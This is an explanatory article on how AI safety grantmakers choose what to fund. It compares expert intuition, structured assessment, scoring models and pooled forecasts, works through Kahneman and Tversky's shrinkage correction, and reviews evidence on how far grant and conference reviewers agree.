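# Expert judgement and structured methods for choosing AI safety research and organisations to fund

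## What is being chosen, and the ways of choosing

AI safety is research and policy work intended to keep advanced AI systems from causing serious harm, including human extinction. AI companies do some of this work in-house. Philanthropists and governments pay for much of the rest through grants to university groups, non-profit organisations and individual researchers. Grantmakers have to compare options as different as a proof technique from learning theory, a team that tests models for dangerous behaviour and a project on international agreements. They will probably never learn how much any one grant lowered the risk.

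So funders rely on judgement. Muehlhauser (2016), in *Efforts to Improve the Accuracy of Our Judgments and Forecasts*, wrote that grant decisions at his employer, the foundation Open Philanthropy, relied crucially on uncertain, subjective judgements about how good the evidence was, how capable the grantees were, and what would happen with and without the grant. Several methods are meant to improve such judgements or to replace part of them with a rule.

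### Agendas and applicants

A funder has to decide which agendas to back, and which applicants or organisations to fund within them. An agenda is a line of research that many projects and organisations may pursue.

Astralis Foundation's *Middle Powers and Transformative AI* (2026), a public call for proposals, separates the choice of what area to fund from the choice of applicants unusually clearly. Before reading any applications, the foundation had decided to fund work on how countries other than the US and China can help make AI safer, and had set aside around $10 million for it. It argued at length for why this work matters, listed the kinds of project it wanted, and described what it looks for in applicants under a separate heading. Most grants are between $100,000 and $2 million.

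To choose an agenda, a funder needs a view on how large the problem is, who else is working on it, and how tractable it is, meaning how much progress a given amount of extra money or work would produce. To choose an applicant, the funder needs to know whether the applicants can do what they propose and what they would do without the grant. A mistake about the agenda is harder to repair, because even an excellent team achieves very little by working on an irrelevant problem.

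Funders disagree about which decision should come first. A May 2026 recruitment post from Coefficient Giving (formerly Open Philanthropy), *AI safety is extremely bottlenecked on grantmakers*, describes three streams of grants: incoming proposals, renewals for past grantees, and new organisations that the grantmakers initiate. For the third, staff look for a critical gap, headhunt a founder to fill it and help the founder get started. This takes far more staff time per dollar, but the team has moved towards it because good applications for many of the gaps never arrived. It closed an open call to free up staff time.

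*EA Funds is launching the Transformative AI Fund* (2026) takes the opposite approach. It argues that a funder who starts from a picture of what should exist finds only ideas that someone already has, while open applications bring in projects nobody thought to ask for. Both views are plausible, but the evidence doesn't yet settle which is better, because Coefficient's post reports strong success with its approach without giving figures and the new fund has no record yet.

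### Who decides in late 2026

Coefficient Giving is by far the largest funder. According to its *2025 Letter from the CEO*, it changed its name in 2025 to reflect a growing focus on working with several donors. Most of its money still comes from Cari Tuna and Dustin Moskovitz, a co-founder of Facebook. Its AI safety commitments rose from $168 million in 2024 to $351 million in 2025. According to its *We're Urgently Scaling Our Work on AI and Biosecurity* (2026), the 2026 total is on track to pass $1 billion, including $352 million in August.

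The foundation has also cut steps from its process. A typical grant now needs active sign-off from one person besides the grantmaker who investigated it. Coefficient approved $10 million towards an institute that will encourage top mathematicians to work on AI safety, and did so twelve days after its first conversation about the idea.

The *AI Safety Funder Bulletin* (2026) estimates Coefficient's 2025 giving somewhat higher, at $400 million. On the bulletin's rough figures, which count some money twice, the foundation supplied about 70% of the field's funding that year. Its share is expected to fall to a little over half in 2026, mainly because the OpenAI Foundation and Longview Philanthropy, which advises large donors, plan to give much more. Even so, a good part of the field's work depends on the judgement of two people at one foundation.

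The Survival and Flourishing Fund (SFF) organises grant rounds, chiefly for Jaan Tallinn, a founding engineer of Skype, and brings in temporary evaluators called Recommenders. Twelve of them took part in the 2025 round, according to SFF's *Further Funding Opportunities Based on the SFF-2025 S-Process Round* (2025). SFF had estimated that it would give away $10–20 million, but its *SFF-2025 S-Process Recommendations Announcement* (2025) put the total at $34.33 million. For the main track of its 2026 round, SFF again planned to give away $10–20 million, with six Recommenders and results due from September.

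The Long-Term Future Fund, for years the funder that small and speculative projects usually approached first, is closing. Since 2017 it has made more than 820 grants totalling just under $35 million, an average of a little over $40,000. Its managers will oversee the distribution of up to three-quarters of its remaining balance, mainly through Lightcone Commons, a new programme that borrows SFF's process. The rest will seed the Transformative AI Fund, which has a new full-time team.

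According to *Closing the LTFF* (2026), the main reason the Long-Term Future Fund didn't hand its name to its successor is that its track record mostly reflects particular people's judgement, and the new team hasn't earned that reputation. Giving What We Can, a charity that advises donors, reached a similar view. It evaluated the old fund in 2023 and decided to rely on it, but in *Effective Altruism Funds* it declines to extend that conclusion to the successor, because the managers are new and the remit has shifted slightly.

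Governments also fund AI safety research. The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a state body that tests advanced models, runs the Alignment Project, a fund for research on making AI systems act as people intend. In February 2026 the Department for Science, Innovation & Technology's *OpenAI and Microsoft join UK’s international coalition to safeguard AI development* announced that over £27 million was available, named a first round of 60 projects in eight countries, and promised a second round for the summer. That round has not appeared. By mid-August the institute had closed applications, and UK AISI's web page *The Alignment Project* said the institute was unlikely to run a similar programme in 2026 but expected to offer other academic grants.

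People disagree about how much expertise these choices require. Under Coefficient's recruitment post, a commenter who has sometimes served as a temporary SFF grantmaker wrote that temporary grantmakers look into the field for a month or two and then move millions of dollars using common sense. The commenter argued that if this works, Coefficient should be able to do it too, and if it does harm, SFF should stop. A Coefficient grantmaker replied that good organisations can have funding gaps for mundane reasons. Some want other donors, some are waiting for a renewal, and some could use more money but not well enough to meet Coefficient's bar. He also wondered whether SFF's evaluators would make the same decisions with more time and context. The exchange did not settle the question, and nobody in it showed what each funder's earlier grants had achieved.

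### Gathering information and combining it

Judging a proposal involves two steps. Someone gathers information by reading the proposal, calling referees or looking up past work, and then a person or a formula combines that information into a verdict. People can do either step by judgement or by rule. Arguments about "experts versus formulas" go wrong when they treat the two steps as one, because an expert can supply the ratings that a formula adds up.

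Gathering by rule means that the funder decides in advance what to look at, and looks at the same things for every applicant. A person may still do the rating. Combining by rule, or mechanical combination, means using a rule fixed in advance to turn the available information into a verdict, such as adding up each applicant's five ratings and funding the highest totals first until the money runs out.

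There are four main ways of choosing:

- **Unaided judgement** is an overall verdict that an expert reaches without fixed criteria, a formula or recorded probabilities.
- **Structured assessment** means rating separate criteria independently and on evidence before any overall verdict. A checklist is its simplest relative: a list of points that the assessor must look at, with or without ratings.
- A **scoring model** is a set of criteria, each with a rating on a scale, plus a stated rule for combining them.
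- **Pooled forecasts** are probabilities that several people give for a definite event, such as a team publishing a working method by a certain date, merged by a rule such as averaging.

| Method | Gathering | Combining |
|---|---|---|
| Unaided judgement | Judgement | Judgement |
| Structured assessment | Rule | Usually judgement |
| Scoring model | Rule | Rule |
| Pooled forecasts | A rule fixes the question; forecasters choose their own evidence | Judgement within each forecaster's head, a rule across forecasters |

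Real funders mix these methods. In the first round of the Alignment Project, which drew more than 800 applications, UK AISI gathered information by rule and people made the final decision. The institute's *Funding 60 projects to advance AI alignment research* (2026) describes how staff assessed every application for relevance, feasibility, innovation, actionability and team capability, and shortlisted 101. The shortlisted applicants worked with the institute to sharpen their plans and budgets, and then expert reviewers and a moderation board assessed the full proposals.

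SFF comes close to the reverse. Its evaluators rank projects by priority, and an algorithm turns their rankings into recommended grants. UKRI, the UK's main public funder of research, plans to trial weighted multi-criteria assessment, which is nearer a scoring model, as part of a set of changes it is introducing from October 2026. Coefficient's arrangement of one investigator and one approver appears to leave most of the combining to judgement.

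### Two kinds of error

Suppose three reviewers score two proposals out of ten. Suppose also that we later learn each proposal's true worth on the same scale, which never happens in practice.

| | Proposal A | Proposal B |
|---|---|---|
| Anna | 9 | 6 |
| Bilal | 5 | 8 |
| Chen | 7 | 4 |
| Average score | 7 | 6 |
| True worth | 5 | 4 |

Both averages are two points too high, and this average error is called bias. The scatter of the three scores around their average is noise, unwanted variation among judgements of the same case. Bias and noise add up exactly when errors are squared. The mean squared error of the six scores is 6.67, of which 4 comes from bias (two squared) and 2.67 from noise.

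Here the noise harms the choice but the bias does not, because it raises both proposals' scores equally. Anna and Chen put A ahead by three points, while Bilal puts B ahead by three. If the funder draws one reviewer at random for each proposal, the weaker proposal comes out ahead in three of the nine possible pairings. Averaging the scores of more reviewers would reduce the noise, but not a bias they share. A shared bias towards one sort of proposal, such as those from famous universities, would distort the ranking even if the reviewers agreed.

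Reliability is how closely repeated or independent ratings of the same thing agree, and in the example it is poor. Predictive validity is how well a rating correlates with the outcome it is supposed to predict. Estimating it takes a long list of proposals with known results. Two proposals are not enough, because if their ratings differ and their outcomes differ, the correlation is always plus or minus one.

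A standard result in the statistics of testing is that the correlation between a rating and an outcome can't exceed the square root of the rating's reliability, provided the errors are independent. Ratings with a reliability of 0.25 can therefore correlate at most 0.5 with later outcomes, even if the funder measures those outcomes perfectly. High reliability doesn't guarantee that ratings predict outcomes. Three reviewers who all score by the length of the applicant's CV will agree closely, even if CV length is unrelated to how the work turns out.

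### The missing outcome

To measure the predictive validity of its reviewers, a funder needs the data in the bottom row of that table for many real proposals, but almost none of this data exists in AI safety.

The most important outcome is preventing a catastrophe, but if none happens, nobody can observe which grant prevented it or whether it would have happened without the funding. Research also takes a long time to prove useful. For example, one Alignment Project grant went to a group including the economists Dirk Bergemann and Stephen Morris, for theory about the incentives and institutions around AI systems. It may be years before anyone can tell whether developers or governments can use that theory.

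Funders rarely follow up the applicants they reject. The Alignment Project turned down at least 740 applications, roughly 700 of them at the first screen. If some were better than the 60 winners, UK AISI has no obvious way of finding out. Coefficient's recruitment post lists more than a decade of observing what its grants did or didn't achieve as one of the foundation's advantages, but that experience covers only the applicants it funded. Even a follow-up of rejected applicants would need careful reading, since a project may fail because nobody funded it. According to UK AISI's *Grants*, the Challenge Fund, another of the institute's grant programmes, is meant for research that would not otherwise happen, but once the institute has funded a project, it can't observe what would have happened without the grant.

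Uneven payoffs make the problem worse. The Transformative AI Fund's founders expect most grants to return little or nothing, with the occasional great success making up for the rest. Two grantmakers might each make 100 grants, with one finding a great success once in 50 grants on average and the other once in 25. Even if everyone could recognise a success on sight, the second grantmaker, though twice as good, would have about a one-in-four chance of ending up with no more successes than the first.

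Funders therefore look at nearer outcomes, each of which leaves something out.

**Milestones** are the quickest to check. The Challenge Fund normally pays grantees monthly in arrears, once they have reported on their milestones. The institute can use these reports to check whether the work is going to plan, but not whether the plan was any good. A team that sensibly drops a dead end can also look bad in them.

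**Papers** and citations are easy to count and come with some outside scrutiny. But counting them misses work that produces private briefings, trained researchers or new organisations, and a heavily cited paper may have done nothing for safety.

**Adoption**, such as an AI company or a government testing team starting to use a method, is closer to the real goal. But a developer can adopt a technique because it is cheap or improves the product, and the measure undervalues research agendas aimed at systems that don't exist yet.

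**Later expert opinion** can take in everything the other measures leave out, including how the field has changed. But it relies on expert judgement again, and the later experts may share the earlier reviewers' assumptions, know who won the money, and disagree among themselves. One commenter on Coefficient's post called the foundation's old grant to OpenAI "fairly terrible" in hindsight. Another expert might weigh the same history differently, and no measurement would show who was right.

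Past funding decisions are also expert opinion, though a funder can easily mistake them for outcomes. UKRI plans a retrospective trial to compare AI's conclusions about old applications with the decisions its reviewers and staff made at the time. Close agreement would show that the software can reproduce those decisions, including any mistakes.

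## When an expert's intuition can be trusted, and how to correct it

A funder that can't measure how well its experts predict can still ask whether they have had a chance to learn to predict well. Gary Klein and Daniel Kahneman, psychologists from rival camps, worked out what such learning requires. Klein had studied firefighters and nurses who made excellent decisions quickly, while Kahneman had run experiments in which intuitive judgement repeatedly went wrong. They expected to disagree about many things, but after comparing their views for several years, they reported in *Conditions for Intuitive Expertise* (2009) that they mostly agreed.

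### The case for skilled intuition

Klein's side of the argument starts with a study from the 1980s, in which he and two colleagues looked at how commanders of fire crews make good decisions with no time to compare options. The commanders usually thought of only one option, though the researchers had expected them to narrow the choice to two. They recognised the kind of fire they were facing, thought of an action that suited it, and imagined carrying it out to see whether it would work. If it had a flaw they changed it, and if they couldn't fix it they moved on to the next most plausible option. Over more than a decade of real and imagined fires, they had learned how flames spread and what a house looks like before it collapses.

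Nurses in a neonatal intensive care unit could tell that a baby was developing a life-threatening infection before blood tests came back positive, but at first they couldn't explain how. Researchers talked through particular cases with them and compiled a list of the signs they had noticed. Some were not yet in the medical literature, and a few were the opposite of the signs in adults. A follow-up with nurses at another hospital confirmed the findings, which became the basis of a training programme. A rule that counted only reasons people can put into words would have excluded the nurses' knowledge. A grantmaker who can't say why a proposal worries them may likewise have noticed something real.

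Kahneman and Klein both accept the psychologist Herbert Simon's view that expert intuition is a form of recognition, in which something in the situation brings stored knowledge to mind. By one estimate, a chess master can recognise 50,000 to 100,000 patterns. There is also some experimental support from the two studies in *When should I trust my gut?* (2012), where intuition did better relative to analysis when people had more expertise in the subject.

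A weakness of Klein's evidence is that his research tradition mostly compares experts with less experienced people, and often relies on colleagues to say who the experts are. Kahneman's tradition compares experts with the best prediction a statistical model can make from the same information, which is a much harder test. An experienced clinician can predict better than a novice but worse than a simple formula. However, AI safety funders lack the reliable measure of success and the many similar past cases needed to fit such a formula.

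### The two conditions

Kahneman and Klein agree that an intuition can be trusted when two conditions hold. The environment must be regular enough to contain valid cues, which are signs that reliably indicate what will happen next. The person must also have had the chance to learn those cues through long practice with quick, clear feedback.

An environment can be regular enough to learn from even when outcomes are uncertain. A good poker player loses plenty of hands, but better bets succeed often enough for players to build skill. Traders have almost nothing to learn from share prices, because if public information predicted a share's price well, the price would already reflect it. Kahneman and Klein put long-term political forecasting in the same class, which they call zero-validity. They cite Philip Tetlock's long study of expert forecasts and report that the experts did no better than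 untrained newspaper readers.

"Zero" may be slightly too harsh. Collins's *Expert Political Judgment* summarises Tetlock's results. Experts barely did better than assigning equal chances to three possible outcomes, though they did beat undergraduates, and years of experience made no difference.

Feedback can also be plentiful but misleading. The psychologist Robin Hogarth calls a learning environment kind if its feedback is accurate and reliable, and wicked if feedback is absent or biased. *Is teaching a 'wicked' game?* (2015) gives weather forecasting as his example of a kind environment. *The Importance of the Task in Analyzing Expert Judgment* (Stewart and colleagues, 1997) found that forecasts of temperature and precipitation were highly accurate and that forecasters agreed closely. One of Hogarth's examples of a wicked environment is the practice of an early twentieth-century physician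 who seemed to have a gift for spotting which patients were about to develop typhoid. He checked his hunches by feeling patients' tongues without washing his hands in between, and his predictions came true because he was spreading the disease.

The physician presumably felt sure of himself. Confidence is a poor guide because people can't tell whether their own intuitions come from skill. Confidence depends heavily on how coherent a story is, even when the evidence for it is weak. Kahneman learned this in the Israeli army, where he assessed candidates for officer training. He felt that he got to know each candidate and could predict how well they would do in combat. Statistics from the officer school showed that the assessments predicted almost nothing, but he still felt he could predict performance after learning this.

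*Competence in experts* (Shanteau, 1992) argued that researchers disagreed about experts because they studied different tasks. Researchers who found flawed judgement had mostly studied people who predict human behaviour, such as clinical psychologists, while those who found impressive skill had studied experts in static subjects such as physics. As Kahneman and Klein recount, Shanteau's review found real expertise in astronomers, test pilots, livestock judges, mathematicians, physicists and accountants, among others, but poor performance in stockbrokers, court judges, intelligence analysts, college admissions officers and personnel selectors.

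Grantmaking involves work like that of professions on both lists. Checking a proof is a mathematician's work, while picking a team is closer to a personnel selector's. Nurses, physicians and auditors appeared on both lists. Auditors, for instance, may do well with hard figures such as unpaid invoices and much worse with signs of fraud. Kahneman and Klein call this uneven skill within a job fractionated expertise, and think it is the rule. "Is this person an expert in AI safety?" is therefore too coarse a question for a funder.

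### Four predictions inside one verdict

In a hypothetical proposal, three researchers ask for $300,000 to build a lie detector for language models, a small program that reads a model's internal activity and flags statements the model represents as false. The grantmaker reviewing it is an experienced machine-learning researcher. Her verdict contains at least four predictions, and she has had far more opportunity to learn to make some of them well than others.

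Her intuition deserves most trust on whether the experiment is sound. Sometimes test examples leak into the training data, a much simpler method would have scored as well, or the detector responds to a sentence's topic rather than to whether it is false. These problems recur, she has met them in her own work, and a rerun often exposes them within days. Sample size is an exception. In a 1969 study, Kahneman and his collaborator Amos Tversky asked methodologists and statisticians, including two who had written statistics textbooks, how many cases various experiments needed, and their intuitive answers were poor. So if the team proposes to test its detector on 40 statements, she should calculate whether that is enough.

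Whether a team can deliver is harder to judge. There are real cues, such as whether the same people have finished similar projects, and grantmakers see reports from the teams they fund. But opportunity to learn isn't always enough, as baseball scouts had plenty of it and a player's looks still swayed them. A grantmaker's judgement is also partly self-fulfilling, because the teams she believes in get money, introductions and encouragement that help them deliver. She rarely sees how other teams would have done with the same help. Her intuition is probably more reliable for a renewal than for a first grant, because a year of dealing with a team gives her cues that an interview doesn't.

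Neither condition holds at all well when she judges whether lie detectors of this kind will matter for much more advanced systems. Nobody has practised on systems that don't exist, and it may take years to learn the answer for a single agenda. In the meantime she can observe citations, invitations and colleagues' enthusiasm. These show what the field likes at present, so she can end up learning to predict fashion while she thinks she is learning to predict importance. In 2016 Muehlhauser similarly distinguished campaigns for criminal justice reform, which have fairly tangible results in the near future, from speculative long-term forecasts about AI. Fast progress in AI shortens the wait for some answers, but it also changes the systems, so what she learned from one generation of models may not hold for the next.

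Some agendas are still better than others. She can ask whether a more capable model could learn to hide its lies from the detector, or whether the method needs labelled examples of lies that nobody will be able to supply. Other people can check arguments like these step by step, and she can't reasonably ask them to trust her intuition instead.

The remaining prediction is whether the work would happen without the grant. This has some regularities, such as that a professor with several other grants is more likely to go ahead unaided than a recent graduate who would have to take another job. But funders rarely follow up with the applicants they reject, so grantmakers get almost no feedback on these predictions. It would take little effort to write to rejected applicants a year later and ask whether they did the project, on what scale and with whose money. Rejected applicants differ from funded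 ones, but their answers would still let grantmakers practise making this prediction.

Researchers often speak of "research taste", a feel for which problems and approaches are worth pursuing. Research taste involves several different predictions. Years of running experiments can teach researchers to predict which experiments will give a clear answer, but can't teach them in the same way to predict which answers will matter for later systems, because nobody has checked those predictions against what happened.

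Larrick and Feiler, in *Expertise in Decision Making*, warn against treating coherent reasoning as proof of expertise, since an astrologer can be consistent and even eloquent. They cite the psychologist Anders Ericsson, who requires experts to show superior performance that they can reproduce, because a handful of successes nearly always involves some luck. By that standard, one celebrated paper is weak evidence of its author's research taste. A long run of sound experiments is good evidence of the author's taste in experiments, but much weaker evidence of their taste in research agendas.

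Kahneman and Klein disagree about judgements of this kind. McKinsey Quarterly asked them about major business decisions, including investments in research and development. Klein thought that none of these decisions were made in a high-validity environment, but that they had enough structure for executives to listen to their intuitions and then imagine how each option might go wrong. Kahneman was warier of intuition when a problem is nearly unique, because people may miss entire aspects of it.

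They also disagreed about when to use intuition. Klein thought that quick early judgements help people see which information is relevant, and that techniques for avoiding errors can get in the way of insight. Kahneman would postpone intuition as long as possible. Kahneman seems right about assessing applications, because grantmakers, unlike fire commanders, can wait, even at a foundation that approves a grant in twelve days. Klein's worry matters more when grantmakers go out looking for new projects, where following up a bad hunch takes little more than a phone call.

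### How intuitive predictions go wrong

People have intuitions whether or not they have any skill. In *On the Psychology of Prediction*, Kahneman and Tversky (1973) argued that many of these intuitions come from representativeness, or judging an outcome likely because it resembles the evidence.

In one experiment, 114 psychology graduate students read a sketch of "Tom W.", an intelligent, orderly man with a liking for corny puns and little sympathy for other people. They ranked nine subjects by how likely he was to be studying each. A separate group ranked the same subjects by how closely he resembled the typical student in each. The two sets of rankings correlated at 0.97. More than 95% of the psychology students thought Tom was more likely to be in computer science than in humanities and education, although a third group estimated that humanities and education had about three times as many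 students. The psychology students relied on the sketch even though they had a low opinion of the personality tests behind it.

Even worthless evidence can lead people to ignore base rates, meaning how common something is in the whole group. Kahneman and Tversky told some people that a set of 100 descriptions covered 30 engineers and 70 lawyers, and told others the reverse. When asked about a man they knew nothing else about, people correctly gave a 30% or 70% chance that he was an engineer, depending on their group. After they read a description of "Dick" that had no bearing on either profession, the typical answer in both groups was 50%. A grantmaker makes the same mistake if she is excited by a proposal because it reads like the early work behind a famous result, and forgets how many failed projects read like that too.

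A related error is to answer an easier question without noticing. Kahneman and Klein give the example of Julie, a university student in her final year who could read fluently at the age of four. Asked to guess her average grade, most people judge how impressive her early reading was and choose a grade that is about as impressive. Funders may similarly be tempted to judge how clever a proposal is, because it is much harder to judge how much the project would reduce the risk from AI.

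The halo effect makes this worse, because one strong impression influences judgements of unrelated qualities. If the leader of the lie-detector team talks brilliantly about mathematics, the grantmaker starts to see the budget as more realistic and the agenda as more important. The four predictions are no longer independent, but because they now agree, the grantmaker feels surer of all of them.

Kahneman and Tversky found this misplaced confidence in an experiment with aptitude tests. They told people that all the tests predicted college grades equally well, but that one pair gave similar results and another pair did not. People were more confident when predicting from the similar pair, although two tests that measure different things give more information. Three glowing references from the same laboratory can have the same effect on a funder.

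But the error that matters most for the correction is that people's predictions are as extreme as their impressions. In a study by Ruth Beyth, students read descriptions of single practice lessons by trainee teachers. Some rated the lesson, and others predicted how good the teacher would be five years later. The predictions were just as extreme as the ratings, even though a lot can happen to a teacher in five years. Grant reviewers have to make a similar prediction when they judge from an application how well the work will turn out.

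Experts can make predictions that are too extreme even when they know how inaccurate such predictions tend to be. Experienced Israeli officers predicted the final grades of more than 200 candidates for officer school, and all of them knew of research showing that their predictions correlated with results at only about 0.2 to 0.4. Predictions that weak should cluster around the average. Instead, the officers predicted the two highest grades exactly as often as the school awarded them. People also tend to be most confident about extreme predictions, especially of outstanding success, and these are the most likely to be far off.

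The same mistake can lead people to learn the wrong lessons from experience. Kahneman and Tversky describe flight instructors who praised excellent manoeuvres, saw the next attempt go worse, and concluded that praise does harm. An excellent manoeuvre is partly due to luck, so the next one is usually worse whatever the instructor says. A funder reviewing grants for renewal could similarly conclude that its best first-year grantees have become complacent. On average, those grantees will look less impressive in their second year even if none of them has.

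### The five-step correction

In *Intuitive Prediction*, Kahneman and Tversky (1977) proposed a procedure for making an expert's predictions less extreme while keeping the knowledge behind them. They imagined an analyst leading the expert through the procedure, though experts can also do it alone.

Suppose the foundation scores each of its grants after three years, from 0 to 100, on how much other safety researchers have used the results. The grantmaker loves the lie-detector proposal and wants to predict its score.

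1. She chooses a reference class, a group of similar cases whose results she knows or can estimate. She picks the foundation's past grants to small technical teams.
2. She works out how the results in that class were spread. The average was 20, with many low scores and a few very high ones.
3. She makes an intuitive estimate from the details of this proposal. It is 80.
4. She estimates how well such intuitions predict results, as a correlation, r. It is 0 if they are useless and 1 if they are perfect. She settles on 0.3.
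5. She moves her estimate towards the class average:

**corrected estimate = group average + r × (intuitive estimate − group average)**

With her numbers, this is 20 + 0.3 × (80 − 20) = 38. Shrinkage means moving an estimate towards the average of its group in proportion to how unreliable the estimate is.

The formula multiplies by r because impressions only partly predict results. Suppose the standard deviation of scores in the class, a measure of their spread, is 30. The proposal impressed her two standard deviations more than the average one, so she predicted a score two standard deviations above the mean of 20, which is 20 + 2 × 30 = 80. But if impressions and results correlate at r = 0.3, proposals that impressive score on average only 0.3 × 2 = 0.6 standard deviations above the mean, which is 20 + 0.6 × 30 = 38. The formula would predict 20 for every proposal if r were 0, and would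 leave her 80 unchanged if r were 1.

An estimate that she has already toned down doesn't need the full correction. To check whether she has done so, Kahneman and Tversky suggest that she estimate what share of proposals in the class would have impressed her more, and what share of results were higher than 80. If the two shares are about equal, she has matched her prediction to her impression and the full correction applies.

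The formula doesn't remove general optimism. Suppose her estimates have the right spread but average 40 for a class whose results average 20. This proposal is then only 40 points above her average estimate, and the calculation should be 20 + 0.3 × (80 − 40) = 32. Such optimism may well be common, since Kahneman and Tversky's earlier experiments found that people often guess higher when their information gets worse.

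Shrinkage doesn't change the ranking of proposals that share a reference class and an r. It matters when the funder compares a proposal with a fixed bar, or compares proposals that are not equally predictable. For example, a plain replication study might get an intuitive estimate of only 60. But if r for replication studies is 0.6 and their average is also 20, the corrected estimate is 44, which is higher than the lie detector's 38.

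Kahneman and Tversky acknowledged that nobody had systematically evaluated their procedure. The algebra is standard, but that doesn't show that people who follow the five steps choose better. They also let the expert decide at the end whether to accept the corrected figure, keep the original or settle in between, so a grantmaker could easily avoid the correction for the proposals they like most.

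### Choosing the reference class and r

The choice of reference class can change the corrected estimate a lot, because the group average gets a weight of 1 − r, or 70% when r = 0.3. If the grantmaker had picked a class with an average of 35, the corrected estimate would have been 48.5. With the original class, she would have needed an intuitive estimate of 115 to get the same result, on a scale that stops at 100.

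Kahneman and Tversky discuss which class of books a publisher should use to predict a new book's sales. The class of all hardback novels is large and its sales are well known, but the books in it vary widely. Books by the same author are more similar, but the new book's sales may fall outside their range. They suggest that books on the same topic might be the best compromise. For the lie detector, the compromise might be all past projects that tried to read a model's internal activity. The grantmaker should include forgotten projects, because a class of only famous ones would have far too high an average. A class of only funded projects may also make a new applicant look too promising, since those projects had already passed a selection.

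If no results exist for any sensible reference class, the expert can predict something else. Kahneman and Tversky note that the costs of developing different technologies are hard to compare, but the percentages by which projects exceed their budgets are much easier to compare. Similarly, instead of predicting how much a project will reduce risk, a funder could use the records of similar teams to predict what share of the planned experiments will be finished on time, as long as it remembers that this doesn't measure risk reduction.

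Another option is to use similar cases. To predict England's share of a future transport market, Kahneman and Tversky would start from its current shares in other technologies and adjust for the trend. A funder could similarly look at how often older machine learning methods stayed useful when the systems changed. Several reference classes will usually be defensible, so it makes sense to try two or three and see whether the decision changes. Kahneman and Tversky concede that some questions, such as when someone will find an effective cure for leukaemia, have little or nothing to compare with. There is almost as little to compare with when judging whether a research agenda will matter for advanced AI.

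The best source for r is a record of past predictions and results. The next best is the measured track records of reviewers elsewhere. If neither exists, Kahneman and Tversky suggest placing the task on a rough scale between things people predict badly, such as share prices, and things they predict well, such as temperature.

They also offer a quick way to estimate r. The expert imagines many pairs of cases and estimates the proportion, p, in which she would correctly predict which case will do better. Then r is roughly 2p − 1. In their example, a publisher expects to be right about 80% of pairs, so r is 0.6. If he predicts sales of 12,000 for a book in a category that averages 4,000, the corrected estimate is 8,800.

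A grantmaker who expects to be right about 65% of pairs would get r = 0.3. Kahneman and Tversky call this approximation crude, and it tends to shrink predictions too much. If impressions and results both follow a bell curve, getting 65% of pairs right corresponds to a correlation of about 0.45, which would put the lie detector at 47. But people probably overstate p, because results look more predictable in hindsight and it is easy to remember strong first impressions that turned out right.

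If the grantmaker doesn't know r, she can try a range of values, such as 0.1 to 0.5, which gives corrected estimates from 26 to 50. If she would make the same decision at both ends, she can stop there. If not, the decision depends on how good her judgement is, and she should probably get other opinions before spending the money.

She can also use a different r for each part of the verdict, fairly high for the soundness of the experiment and close to zero for the importance of the agenda. At r = 0, every agenda in the same class gets the same score, however strongly she feels about them. If she thinks one is far better, she has to give reasons that others can check, or show that it belongs in a class with a better record.

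### What happens to the rare outstanding project

Many research funders hope for a few great successes, but a corrected estimate will almost never predict one. Kahneman and Tversky accept this, but reply that a fallible judge can correctly identify a few exceptional cases only by wrongly calling many others exceptional.

For a rough estimate, assume again that impressions and results follow bell curves, with a correlation of 0.3. Of the proposals in the top 1% for how much they impress the grantmaker, about 5.6% will end up in the top 1% for results. That is more than five times the rate for proposals in general, but if she predicted that each of them would be outstanding, she would be wrong about 94% of the time. She would also miss about 94% of the projects that turned out to be outstanding.

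A corrected estimate of 38 is an average over a very wide range of possible results, so it doesn't mean that the lie detector will be mediocre. Kahneman and Tversky note that, under standard assumptions, the range for one case is √(1 − r²) times the range for its class. At r = 0.3 that is 95%, so the grantmaker's opinion has narrowed the range by only 5%. If she reports the 38 without the range, a committee may well mistake an uncertain project for a mediocre one.

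The formula needs particular care when a few projects are worth far more than the rest. Suppose one project in a hundred is outstanding and worth 1,000, and the others are worth 10 each, for an average of about 20. The grantmaker thinks this proposal is outstanding and estimates its value at 1,000. With r = 0.3, the formula gives 314. This is far too high, because the 0.3 was for results that follow a bell curve. Here half of all the value comes from 1% of the projects, and the correlation between her estimates and the true values drops to about 0.05. A proposal in her top 1% has only a 5.6% chance of being outstanding, so it is worth about 65 on average. That is still more than three times the average for all projects, so the grant may be worth making even though the project will probably not be outstanding.

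## How well experts pick research projects and organisations

A grantmaker without a record of her own predictions can estimate r, the correlation between judgements and results, from studies of other reviewers. Researchers have estimated it for grant proposals, conference papers, research ideas and young companies. They have studied agreement between reviewers more often, because that requires only a second set of reviews, whereas results take years. Agreement also matters because the reliability of a rating limits how well it can predict results.

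### How far reviewers agree

In 1981 Stephen Cole, Jonathan Cole and Gary Simon published a study of proposals to the National Science Foundation (NSF), a large US government funder of research. They sent 25 funded and 25 unfunded proposals in each of chemical dynamics, economics and solid-state physics to new reviewers, using a copy of NSF's procedure. The Coles concluded that an equally qualified group of reviewers would have reversed perhaps 25 to 30% of the decisions. Since NSF had funded half of these proposals, coin tosses would have reversed 50%. Stevan Harnad criticised the published report for leaving out crucial details.

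Elizabeth Pier and colleagues (2018) found even less agreement when they recreated the review process of the National Institutes of Health (NIH), the main US funder of biomedical research. Their 43 reviewers assessed 25 applications, and the study found no agreement between reviewers of the same application in either their scores or their written comments. But all 25 projects had eventually won funding, some only after revision. Good proposals are harder to tell from each other than from bad ones, so reviewers would probably agree more about the full set of applications a funder receives.

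Other studies fall between these two. According to *Individual versus general structured feedback to improve agreement in grant peer review*, intraclass correlations, a standard measure of agreement, ranged from 0.18 to 0.37 across nine NSF programmes. They ranged from 0.38 to 0.55 at the Austrian Science Fund, in data covering 23,414 ratings.

The best evidence on how well experts judge AI research comes from NeurIPS, a leading machine learning conference that sent about 10% of its submissions to two independent committees in 2014 and again in 2021. *Inconsistency in Conference Peer Review* (Cortes and Lawrence, 2021) reports the 2014 results, and *Has the Machine Learning Review Process Become More Arbitrary* (Beygelzimer, Dauphin and colleagues, 2023) reports the 2021 results. Each paper is by the researchers who ran that year's selection.

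| | 2014 | 2021 |
|---|---|---|
| Papers reviewed twice | 166 | 882 |
| Split decisions | 25.9% | 23.0% |
| Split decisions expected by chance | 37.5% | 35.1% |
| Accepted papers that the other committee rejected | 49.5% | 50.6% |
| Rejected papers that the other committee accepted | 17.5% | 14.9% |
| Correlation between the committees' average scores | 0.55 | 0.59 |

If NeurIPS had repeated its selection with different reviewers, about half of the accepted papers would have changed. The estimate from the 2014 experiment is imprecise because each committee accepted only about 44 of the papers in the experiment. Cortes and Lawrence put the share that would have stayed the same at between 38% and 62%. The 2021 experiment had five times as many papers and gave almost the same result.

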